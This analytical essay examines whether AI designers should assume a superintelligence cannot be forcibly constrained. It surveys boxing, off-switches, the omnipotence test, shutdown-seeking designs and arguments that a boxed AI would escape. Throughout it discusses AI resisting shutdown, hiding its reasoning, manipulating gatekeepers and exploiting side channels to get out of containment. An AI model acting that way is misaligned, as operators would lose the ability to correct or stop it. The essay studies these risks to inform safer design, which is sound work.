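# Should designers assume that advanced AI cannot be forcibly constrained?

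## What the assumption says and where it comes from

The idea that designers should assume an advanced AI cannot be restrained by force is a principle of AI safety. It comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a plan for an AI that would be good for people, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He told designers that it is "conservative" to assume "that AIs cannot be forcibly constrained". A designer who follows him cannot rely on a locked room, a threat or an off-switch to hold the AI, and has to make it safe in some other way. It is easy to confuse whether the assumption is true with whether it makes sense to design by it even if it may be false.

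Here, "advanced AI" means a superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. An external constraint is anything that restricts such an AI regardless of what it wants. The term follows a survey that Yampolskiy (2015) wrote with Kaj Sotala, which covers "external constraints" on an AI's behaviour separately from AIs that are "safe due to their internal design".

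External constraint takes two main forms, boxing and coercion. Boxing means isolating an AI so that it can affect the world only through narrow, guarded channels. The usual example is a computer with no network connection, a text-only screen, and a human gatekeeper who controls what the AI may send out or whether it is released. A box can fail if the gatekeeper gives in to the AI, or through a side channel, which is a path for information or influence that the builders did not intend. Coercion means making an AI comply through threats, punishments or rewards that others control. An off-switch fits both categories, because operators can use it to cut the AI off or as a threat.

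The alternative to constraining an AI is alignment, which means giving it goals that don't lead it to do what its designers would otherwise have to prevent. In the same way, a shop doesn't need to lock the till to stop an honest cashier from stealing. Yudkowsky used the terms "Friendly" and "unFriendly" AI for what later writers mostly call "aligned" and "misaligned" AI.

### Forerunners

Alan Turing considered the off-switch as early as 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him supposing, for the sake of argument, that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He still expected our species to feel humbled, and then moved on to another point.

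In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He worried that even an operator with a working switch might not know "until too late" when to use it, because a machine that handles its data faster than people can follow may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared the operator to a patient who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He argued that if people use a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere" once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

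That conditional already has the same form as the 2001 assumption, and it does not require a superintelligence. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsold stock, though nothing in the factory resists anyone. Wiener also made a separate argument about intelligence. An owner wants a slave to be both clever enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman. He thought such a slave must often have ended up controlling his master. This is a guess about ancient households, and it is a weaker argument than his point about speed.

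The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

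Good's proviso relies on the machine to provide the method of control, so people get that method only if the machine is already willing to help them. He leaves open what would constrain an unwilling machine. Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine, and his paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building one early. But he found it curious that people so seldom made the point about docility outside science fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in his essay *Technological Singularity* and argued that confinement is impractical.

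### What "conservative" means

Yudkowsky's sentence ends a paragraph about what designers may not rely on. It covers every AI advanced enough to make plans about the real world, including AIs far beyond that point. He thought such systems might pass the human level very quickly, because they could rewrite themselves, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out any safety method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He wrote that such methods might work for a while but "will fail utterly in the long term".

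Yudkowsky makes a flat prediction about ignorance and false belief. He then turns to force with the word "Similarly", but writes only that a certain assumption is "conservative". He puts that word in quotation marks because he means something particular by it.

He explains it with a toll bridge. A careful person forecasting the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a careful engineer designing it assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Their figures differ by a factor of twenty, but both are conservative because the forecaster is guarding against a revenue shortfall and the engineer against a collapse. Neither needs to believe that the assumed traffic will actually occur.

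Similarly, a cautious AI forecaster who is wary of hype assumes slow progress and weak machines, but a cautious designer must assume fast progress and powerful ones. Yudkowsky adds that a bridge built for tanks can also carry minivans, but one built for minivans can't carry a tank, and that the stakes are far higher if a tank arrives.

He then sets out two tables of paired assumptions, and four of the rows concern force. The forecaster allows months or years for an AI to rise above the human level, while the designer assumes a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence within hours or weeks. A box that its builders planned to improve alongside the AI would be no use on that timetable, nor would a committee that meets once a week.

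Another row concerns the AI's power. The forecaster pictures an AI that works inside the world economy and has to cooperate with people to get anything done, whatever its goals. The designer assumes that the AI has "independent strong nanotechnology", meaning it can build what it likes from molecules up without human factories or suppliers. Yudkowsky warns that in this case "game-theoretical considerations cannot be assumed to apply". This is the row that counts against coercion, because threats and rewards work on someone who needs something others control, and the designer is supposed to assume an AI that doesn't.

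The forecaster's entry on the off-switch is that someone can always pull the plug on the first version if it goes wrong. The designer's entry is "Get it right the first time", which means the first version must contain no error from which people could not recover. This rules out any plan that depends on pulling the plug, without predicting that pulling it would fail.

In the remaining row, the designer assumes that the AI's thinking is opaque and that it would probably manage to hide hostile thoughts if it tried. The convenient alternative is that people could observe its thinking and know for certain that it is Friendly. A gatekeeper decides based on what he can see, so if the designer's assumption is true, a box is weaker even when its walls are perfect. This also makes Wiener's worry more serious, because the machine may be concealing information from its operator as well as acting too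 fast for him to get it.

Each row in the tables is a separate test of a design, so the rows don't have to fit together as one scenario. In the second table, designers also assume many AIs with different goals, any one of which could do severe damage, although Yudkowsky's own default picture was a single self-improving AI. He expected the first AIs to run on ordinary computers with several identical processors, but still thought it fair to demand a method that would work on mismatched and error-prone hardware. The hard takeoff row is a forecast as well as a test. He writes that he pictures an ultrarapid takeoff partly because he thinks it is "actually the most likely scenario". A reader who doubts that forecast can still accept the row as a test.

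Yudkowsky acknowledges that one can always make engineering assumptions "so conservative that the problem becomes impossible". He thought an AI that starts out too stupid might be such a case, because perhaps no training given to it would last as it became more intelligent. He argues that overdesign is worth having, "especially when it costs very little", and advises against giving up early, since designing for the hard case may take less effort than people expect. He offers no estimate to support this hunch, but the toll-bridge argument depends on it, because engineers don't design bridges for a thousand times the expected traffic.

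### Three claims in one sentence

People can use the sentence about force to make at least three claims. The factual claim is that a superintelligence would defeat any external constraint. The design rule, which doesn't depend on the factual claim being true, is that a design must be safe even if every external constraint fails. The priority claim is that external constraint deserves little effort or reliance.

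Suppose an engineer has built a box that she thinks has a 90% chance of holding a superintelligence that is trying to get out. She therefore rejects the factual claim. She still follows the design rule and refuses to switch on any AI whose goals she would not trust outside the box, because a 10% chance of losing everything is far too high. But she also spends half her budget on the box, because she might have made a mistake about the goals without noticing. If she puts the chance of such a mistake at 1%, the box reduces the chance of disaster to 0.1%, which seems well worth the money. So she rejects the priority claim too, and her position is consistent. Her box is a fallback, a safeguard she does not expect to use but adds in case the main one fails.

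The three claims also depend on different evidence. Supporting the factual claim requires showing that no confinement, threat or off switch would work, which is a very general conclusion about a kind of machine that nobody has examined. The design rule requires much less evidence, only that there is real doubt the constraints would hold, that their failure would be a disaster, and that designers can bear the burden of following the rule. The priority claim depends on how much another year of work on constraints would achieve compared with a year of work on alignment. Even a proof of the factual claim would not settle that comparison, because builders may want to constrain AIs that are not yet superintelligent.

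Yudkowsky went further than the design rule. He asks readers to assume that an unFriendly AI beyond the human level "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even in a locked basement with no Internet access and only a text terminal, and that one loose on the Internet is "definitely" a total loss. This is close to the factual claim, though qualified by "probably". He doesn't argue for it there because, he says, the consequences of failure belong to a different theory.

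He also comes close to making the priority claim. He writes that people who fear betrayal by an AI imagine piling up safeguards against things that would happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong, and he thinks this effort is misplaced. Once an AI no longer wants to be Friendly, he writes, "you've already lost." He says a programmer who starts thinking in terms of "controlling" the AI should lose his licence. He also has a practical reason, which is that a rule that conflicts with the rest of an AI's goals needs another rule to protect it, and that rule needs protecting in turn, until the programmers have to fear every gain in the AI's ability.

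Yudkowsky still recommended an automatic brake. Suppose a self-improving program normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself in a day. He wanted a counter that pages the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down if it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. The counter has to check after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour. In a gentler version, the program stops improving itself at 50,000 unreviewed improvements and is shut down only if the count reaches 51,000. He thought every self-improving system should have such a brake, including those whose builders were not aiming at general intelligence.

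This is an external constraint, and Yudkowsky gives it a modest role. He calls it "only a makeshift safeguard", but one easy and simple enough to be worth having, and he expects it to work on a young AI that cannot yet notice the brake and wonder what it is for. Using such a brake fits the design rule better than it fits "you've already lost". With a more mature AI, he writes, "safeguards must be cooperative", meaning that the AI has to find the reason for them within its own goals.

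## The case for designing as though force will fail

The engineer with the 90% box rejected the factual claim but followed the design rule because people would lose too much if the box failed. A designer might also follow the rule because she thinks an AI that looks for a way out of its box is faulty, whether or not it finds one.

### The stakes

Yudkowsky compared an AI that controls traffic with one that has strong nanotechnology. The traffic AI could endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, while the nanotechnology AI could affect billions of people. He wrote that, by strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the nanotechnology AI should weigh as much in planning as a 100% chance of the traffic AI. About six billion people were alive in 2001, and 0.1% of that is six million, so the expected harm is roughly equal.

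He added that he is not "a strictly arithmetical utilitarian", someone who decides purely by adding up expected gains and losses. He concluded from the calculation only that planners should consider how bad a scenario is as well as how likely it is. This caution is sensible, because if the imagined loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs a certain disaster. A planner who relied on such calculations alone would spend everything on far-fetched scenarios. His more modest conclusion holds as long as the chance of a very powerful AI is not negligible.

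The same reasoning applies to a box. Suppose a company wants to run a hostile superintelligence in a box that has a 0.1% chance of failing, and that failure would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is eight million lives. The company would need a far smaller chance of failure, and good grounds for believing the figure. Its engineers might calculate that the chance is one in a million. But if one in a hundred such calculations contains a serious mistake, a mistake is ten thousand times more likely than the failure they calculated. Yudkowsky similarly wanted designers to "oversolve" the problem because something unexpected always happens.

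High stakes alone don't justify prioritizing getting the AI's goals right over containing it, though. If a 0.1% chance of failure is intolerable, that is also a reason to spend heavily on stronger containment.

### Safety that depends on weakness

In a later book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky called absolute power a conservative engineering assumption, "exposing broken designs". He wrote that if an AI would hurt people once it had magic, meaning abilities that people could no more understand than a wolf can understand a gun, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets them. In the toll-bridge comparison, the assumption guarded against a heavier load than expected, but here it helps designers find a fault that the AI already has at its present strength.

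*Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an article on the reference website Arbital, turns this idea into a procedure. Designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. They then work out whether the program as written would do something terrible. If it would, they treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power.

The entry gives a hypothetical example. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's code and make the engines explode. The engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because correct code doesn't blow up the rocket under any alignment, and this failure shows that they are handling some more general case wrongly.

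Engineers do accept limits on what they build, however. A lift has a maximum load, and nobody calls it defective because a tank would snap the cable. The rocket is a good comparison only if extreme power in an AI is more like a rare alignment of planets than like a tank in a lift. I think a lift's limit is acceptable because its makers can measure it and it doesn't change. Developers deliberately keep making AIs more capable, and according to Arbital there are obstacles to becoming very confident of any ceiling on an advanced AI's power. Unlike a heavy load, an AI with harmful goals also has a reason to look for whatever its designers overlooked.

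Passing the test is easier than it may sound, because the AI doesn't have to use unlimited power well. It may simply notice that something strange has happened, save itself to disk and stop. Programmers might plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in ability and pause it if they see one, but this works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. An AI that passes the test would pause itself whenever it acquired an ability the programmers had not yet approved, however quickly that happened.

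Designers can apply the same idea to an AI's plans. Suppose the makers of a household robot forbid a hundred harmful plans. When the robot learns a new skill, it may do harm through a plan they never thought to forbid. If they instead permit only a dozen plans, and others very like them, the robot won't use the new skill until someone approves a use for it. This robot is less useful, but its makers don't have to predict what it will learn to do.

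### Why run the search at all?

The omnipotence test is one application of Arbital's broader *Non-adversarial principle*, the rule that designers should never put an AI and its human operators in conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, designers should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it.

The argument for the principle treats an AI as a search. Given a task, the AI works through possible plans until it finds one that achieves the goal. If it is searching for a way onto the Internet and its designers have disconnected it, they are relying on the search to find nothing. They have to think of every route, because the AI needs only one that they missed. Even if they did block every route, they could hardly be confident of it, because they can only check the routes they have thought of. It would be better to design an AI that doesn't start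 the search than to build one that does and add safeguards to oppose it.

According to Arbital, designers are also responsible for the search, because everything that happens inside the computer follows from their code, including whatever the AI does after rewriting it. They have in effect chosen to run a computation that is trying to hurt them. This argument is more convincing for an AI that people write line by line than for one that they train. The developers of a trained model choose the data and the training method, then test the model to find out what it does. Advising them not to run a harmful search is sound, but they may be unable to follow that advice because they may be running one without knowing it.

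Designing as though force will fail still allows for using force as a fallback. Nuclear engineers build a concrete containment shell in case a reactor's core melts, but they don't plan to let the core melt and count on the shell to contain it. Similarly, AI designers should make the AI safe as though it will get onto the Internet whatever they do, and still leave it disconnected.

The omnipotence test follows the same order. Designers first assume that every fallback will fail, and make the AI harmless or able to fail safely without them. Next they assume that this has failed too, and add barriers that could stop an AI of realistic power, such as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. It makes sense to estimate the AI's actual powers at this stage, because the barriers have to match them. None of this supports the strong form of the priority claim, since designers who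 follow the principle still build barriers.

Designing as though force will fail changes how operators should react when a barrier stops an AI from escaping. A failed escape attempt is part of normal operation if the plan is for a box to hold a hostile AI, but it is an emergency if the box is only a fallback. In that case, the attempt shows that something the designers firmly believed about the AI's goals is false, and they need to find out what it was before they do anything else.

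### Unity of will

Yudkowsky thought an AI could agree to safeguards against itself, through what he called "unity of will". In this arrangement, the programmers and the AI have the same aims and judge the AI as they would any third party, so they come to the same decisions about it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the obstacle with John Doe, who tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe." She hears this as advice to look out for Sally Smith, because people automatically put themselves in the speaker's place. But two people judging how far to trust a third can expect to roughly agree. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without evolved selfishness could judge itself as it would a third party. He wrote that young AIs would probably be less trustworthy than people, and that a Friendly one would recognize this about itself as readily as about another AI.

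One of his examples is a human-readable log of the AI's thoughts, kept on storage that the AI can't alter. If a later version decided to hide its thinking, the log would record that decision before the hiding could begin. The AI has to want this log even though the later version may be certain that it has a good reason to hide something.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one later version of the AI in a hundred goes wrong and wants to hide this, while one in a thousand has a good reason to hide something because its programmers are about to make a terrible mistake. If the present AI knows only that a later version wants to hide its thoughts, the odds are ten to one that the later version has gone wrong. A safeguard that blocks all hiding is therefore worth having, even though it will sometimes block the right decision. Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but his argument depends on the programmers'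 bad mistakes being rarer or less harmful than the AI's.

The need for consent also explains his claim that the battle is lost once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly. He was writing about an AI that can rewrite itself, for which "Code has no privileged status." It treats a line of its own code as evidence of what some programmer thought it should do, so programming it to crave ice cream would work no better than typing a message that recommends the craving. Such an AI could remove a restraint it disagreed with, and would restore one it agreed with if someone deleted it.

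*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that an AI can be expected to protect most goals from change, provided it can correctly predict what a change to itself would do. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. The paper concludes that designers should choose an AI that prefers to be Friendly instead of adding a conscience module that restrains it against its preferences. But a murderer has just as much reason to refuse a pill that would make him gentle, and an AI with slightly wrong goals would likewise try to keep them.

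Yudkowsky's claim that "you've already lost" is still too strong. The unalterable log is most useful after an AI has gone wrong, when the AI no longer agrees with the log's purpose. If the programmers read the log in time, they can correct the AI or shut it down, so they haven't lost yet. The claim fits an AI that can already get around everything its makers have built, but Yudkowsky recommended the log for AIs at an earlier stage.

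### What an AI would have to want about its off-switch

An off-switch is a good test of how hard the design rule is to follow, because the desired behaviour is so simple. Suppose designers add a button that saves the AI to disk and stops it. According to Arbital, the non-adversarial principle requires them to ensure that:

- the AI wants the button to exist;
- it wants to stop once someone has pressed the button;
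- it wants the button to follow the operators' decisions, including any change of mind;
- it does not want to influence the operators, either to press the button or to leave it alone;
- it wants nothing to happen or not happen after the press apart from an orderly stop.

Alternatively, the AI might never think about the button, and nothing in its plans would take the button into account.

Almost any task gives an AI a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or want power. Russell makes the same point about curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

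Suppose an AI scores one point for delivering coffee, and its designers add another point for having an off-switch. The AI will keep the switch, but it will still lose the coffee point if someone presses the switch before the coffee arrives. It therefore has an incentive to stop people from pressing it.

The designers next reward the AI for being switched off whenever the operators want that. The AI can then earn both rewards if the operators never want to switch it off, so it has a reason to reassure them, and perhaps to hide whatever would worry them.

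Designers could also give the AI the goal of stopping once its shutdown button is pressed. An AI sent to fetch coffee would then stop, but before the button is pressed, it has a reason to build a second AI to fetch the coffee in its place. The designers can forbid this too, but an AI that searches widely tends to find the closest plan they have not forbidden.

Finally, designers may try to keep the AI from thinking about its shutdown button. But the button is part of the world, so an AI that looks for the best explanation of what it sees will tend to form an idea of it. If robots around the building keep stopping when someone touches a red panel, a good general reasoner will work out what the panel does. Arbital offers no general method for preventing this, and its entry calls putting the whole principle into practice "a major open problem".

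These failures all involve an AI that will consider any action in any domain that achieves its goal. One that considers only a narrow range of approved plans might avoid them, but its designers would have to choose the right range. The design rule may still be sound, but the off-switch example shows that a designer who stops relying on force takes on a problem that was unsolved when the entry was written, and that she may have to leave a powerful AI unbuilt.

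### Making shutdown the goal

If the designers gave the AI more points for being switched off than for fetching coffee, it would have an incentive to get someone to press the button. This breaks the requirement that it should not try to influence the operators. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers creating this incentive on purpose. He proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, and useful work as a secondary goal for when it can't get itself shut down. He credits earlier papers with the idea, especially one by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

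An AI designed to try to shut itself down would keep working as long as it was too weak to succeed. If it turned out to be unexpectedly powerful, it would shut itself down, much as a boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

Conitzer describes two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, which its designers deliberately make weak enough for any AI with a dangerous ability to escape. Just outside it is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. Designers worried about manipulation, for example, can have the inner sandbox open when the AI solves puzzles about what people are thinking. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating the operators, so that the AI reaches the button before it is able to manipulate them.

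Conitzer would also tell the AI to shut down gracefully and quickly, though he acknowledges that this is difficult to specify precisely. He doesn't want it to blow up the world to make sure that it stays off, launch other AIs to check that it has succeeded, or delay while it rearranges the world in its favour.

He then lays out what would have to be true for a proof that the plan works. He represents an AI's abilities as a list of scores, and says that one AI is below another only if it is lower on every score. For every dangerous list of scores *c*, there must be a lower list *a* that meets four conditions:

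1. Any AI at *a* or above can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will at some point test an AI with scores *b*, between *a* and *c*, and finish the test before trying anything more powerful.
3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. People will then stop making stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. If someone did, people would already have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. Suppose persuasion is the only ability that matters, that it becomes dangerous at a score of 80, and that an AI can open the inner sandbox at 50. Testing an AI that scores 60 gives the warning in time. But if people go straight from an AI that scores 45 to one that scores 85, they get no warning.

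The proof is valid, but Conitzer says its assumptions are strong. The first condition requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The second rules out sudden jumps, so the plan offers little protection in a hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky told designers to assume. Meeting the third condition is itself an alignment problem, since training might produce an AI that only appears to have the shutdown goal, or one that delays shutdown to finish its other work. Conitzer also mentions that under some theories of rational choice, the AI might first help similar AIs shut down, expecting them to do the same for it.

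He gives as much attention to what people might do. After a shutdown, a company could strengthen the inner sandbox and try again until the AI did its job, which would defeat the purpose. People might also come to depend on an AI that worked for years before reaching the button. They might not use the method at all if the AI wasted effort trying to escape, although he thinks designers could make it give up quickly.

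Unlike an ordinary prisoner, Conitzer's AI is meant to get through the first wall. If its designers have specified the goal correctly, more power makes it more likely to stop, and it would pass the omnipotence test because it would switch itself off even if it suddenly became omnipotent. But if the goal is badly specified, an omnipotent AI could destroy the world to guarantee that nobody ever restarted it. Conitzer recommends the method as one tool among others and warns against false confidence, which is about as much as his argument supports.

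### Whether designers can limit the gap

Conitzer's argument requires AIs to improve in small enough steps. Commenting on the omnipotence test on Arbital, someone named Paul argues that if changes are small enough, the test may demand too much. He asks whether a system with many interacting parts, or a world with many AIs, must remain safe if one part or AI becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thinks this would be a nice but ambitious property, and he isn't convinced that it matters much.

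One AI can check another's software for sabotage as long as the AI that wrote it isn't too much more capable than the checker. Paul doesn't expect a huge gap in capability to arise unnoticed, because AIs would be designing the new AIs and would see it coming. Whether to design for such a gap then depends on how plausible it is. He anticipates the objection that if a large enough gap would be disastrous, nobody should trust the real gap to be small. He doesn't find this compelling "when we can say relatively precisely what kind of differential is small enough".

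Yudkowsky replied that a system is faulty if it becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead of another. He said its designers should make it detect the gap and then limit the stronger part, suspend itself or fail safely in some other way. He asked what mechanism would otherwise keep it safe. Another commenter thought he had misread the objection, since Paul seemed to be saying that the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

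I find Yudkowsky's reply persuasive where a detector is easy to build. If Paul can say how large a gap is safe, designers know what the detector should look for, and they lose little by stopping the system when the gap exceeds that size. But the detector has to measure an AI that may be cleverer than its checker and may be hiding what it can do. If the gap opens suddenly, the detector may fail for the same reason as the checker. Designers would then still have to estimate how likely a sudden gap is, as Paul said, and the omnipotence test doesn't help with that.

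### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, brought a version of the argument to a wider audience at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes him on technology companies' hopes of keeping people dominant over submissive AIs: "That's not going to work." He said the AIs will be much smarter than people and will find ways around such control. This is close to the factual claim, and Hinton is more confident in it than the design rule requires.

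His explanation resembles the coffee example in that he expects any smart AI to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). So he wants developers to give AIs something like a maternal instinct. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby can't force her to do anything, but she cares about it. He added that most superintelligent mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason.

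It probably isn't the only model. In an earlier post reported by Futurism, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers who are smarter than they are. His examples involve much smaller differences in intelligence, though, and advisers need their salaries and have to obey the law.

A bigger problem with Hinton's comparison is that a baby controls very little. Its mother decides where it lives and what it eats, and she wouldn't let it switch her off. An AI that cared for people in this way might resist shutdown because it thought they needed it, in which case it would pass Hinton's test but fail the off-switch test. People who want to keep the final decision therefore can't rely on an AI's affection alone.

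LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of what he himself had advocated for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. In what LeCun calls "objective-driven AI", a system can act only to achieve the goals people give it, subject to guardrails its designers build in. These guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks such rules would do for AIs what instincts do for animals.

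So LeCun keeps the submission that Hinton said would fail, but he makes it one of the AI's own drives. This avoids Hinton's objection if the AI wants to defer to people. But if the guardrails only block actions that it would otherwise choose, they are closer to the conscience module that Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected. A clever enough AI would then look for harmful plans that the rules allow, such as using scissors when the rule covers only knives.

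## The case that a boxed superintelligence would get out

Some writers accept the factual claim, at least for boxes. If they are right, nobody could build the engineer's box, which has a 90% chance of holding a superintelligence that wants to escape. They argue from how fast the AI thinks, how little of its behaviour people can foresee, what people would have to let out of the box to use the AI, and how long the box would have to last.

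### A prisoner with more time

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being confined to their house with only limited data access to their masters outside. If the masters thought a million times more slowly than the prisoner, he writes, there is "little doubt" that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

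At that ratio, one day for the guards is a million days, or about 2,700 years, for the prisoner. If a guard takes ten seconds to answer, the prisoner has almost four months to plan his next remark. Vinge allows years for the escape, but he measures them in the prisoner's time, and five of those years pass in less than three minutes for the guards.

Vinge chose the factor of a million as an illustration. *The Problem* (2024), which sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But a computer may need a great many switches to do the work of one neuron, so an AI would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Even if it thought only thirty times faster, it would do about a month's worth of human thinking for each day that passed outside the box.

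Thinking faster also doesn't give the prisoner an ability it lacks. Vinge called fast but otherwise human thought "weak superhumanity", and he asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would give a dog's mind any human insight. A dog that can't understand a lock in a day may not understand it in 2,700 years. The argument therefore works only if the prisoner could find a way out given enough time.

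If the minds are good enough, speed alone might come close to superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a being would be as far above us as we are above dogs. But the project also had to build factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have replaced them.

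Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares accept that a fast-thinking AI would still have to wait for physical experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast mind to avoid much of the waiting by choosing quicker tests, running many at once, or learning more from old observations. Einstein's theory of general relativity, for example, explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during an eclipse.

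A boxed AI has fewer of these options. If its gatekeeper types forty words a minute, an AI with Vinge's speed advantage waits seventeen days of its own time for each word. It can plan at length between words, but it has to wait for his replies to learn what persuades him, and he may notice what it is doing. It can experiment on the computer it runs on without waiting for anyone to reply. Speed should therefore help an AI more in looking for a side channel than in persuading a person.

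Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a mathematical model to estimate how far intelligence can speed up discovery. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time. It picks the best one available with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. A perfect agent (β = 1) succeeds at most ten times as often as an ordinary one (β = 0.1), and it approaches that limit when useful hypotheses are very rare.

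Every test takes the same time, whichever agent runs it. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect agent needed 9.4 units of time to finish its discoveries in a digital setting, but 902 in a physical one where each test took a hundred times longer. Some simulations made agents wait for permission at certain steps. In the digital setting, this reduced the advantage of an agent with β = 0.9 over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the cleverer agent wasted little time otherwise and so the waits slowed it proportionally more.

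A gatekeeper who must approve each request causes this kind of delay. But the limit of ten follows from setting β at 0.1 for the ordinary agent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a cleverer agent to invent a quicker test, which the model doesn't allow. Luuk also accepts that these limits are weaker in purely digital work, and that an intelligent enough system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure if it had the knowledge and access. So his results are better evidence against the sudden invention of new physical technology than against an escape through the box's own software.

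### Moves that nobody can list

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a different advantage. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play. If he could always predict its next move, he could play as well as it does. But he can contain the same program outside the game, because he knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

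In the strong form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognize the AI's winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone trying to cool a house in the eleventh century could understand bringing in cold water from the river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that because people understand human minds poorly, a superintelligence might influence its gatekeeper in a way the gatekeeper wouldn't understand even if he saw the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that boxing "can only work on relatively weak AGIs" (artificial general intelligences).

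A novice playing a chess program can't predict its moves, but he can be confident that it will do nothing except play chess, because it can output only chess moves and thinks only about chess. The builders of a box can't predict what their AI will write, but they likewise expect it to do nothing except write. They have less reason for confidence than the novice, because a box restricts what the AI can output but not what it thinks about. An AI that can give good advice on medicine or engineering has to know a lot about the world, and it can consider how its words will affect whoever reads them.

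A computer is also part of the physical world. Yudkowsky notes that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless the player finds a way to pay a bystander to punch the opponent. The more an AI understands about its surroundings, the more trying to contain it resembles a novice playing chess against an expert.

But an opponent whose moves nobody can list may still have no winning move. A beginner with a king and queen who has learned the standard checkmate will beat a chess program that has only its king left, however strong the program is. If nobody can list an AI's possible moves, that is a good reason to distrust any list of the escape routes that builders have blocked. The claim that a boxed superintelligence would get out also requires that every usable box has a way out and that the AI can find it.

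Some plans may be beyond any intelligence. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about ten days. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only ten days. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. This could make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term, although they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much this chaos affects behaviour.

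A con artist doesn't need to predict his victim's thoughts ten days ahead, because he can adjust his story after each reply. A boxed AI could do the same, so a limit on long-range prediction wouldn't necessarily protect the gatekeeper.

### The dilemma of use

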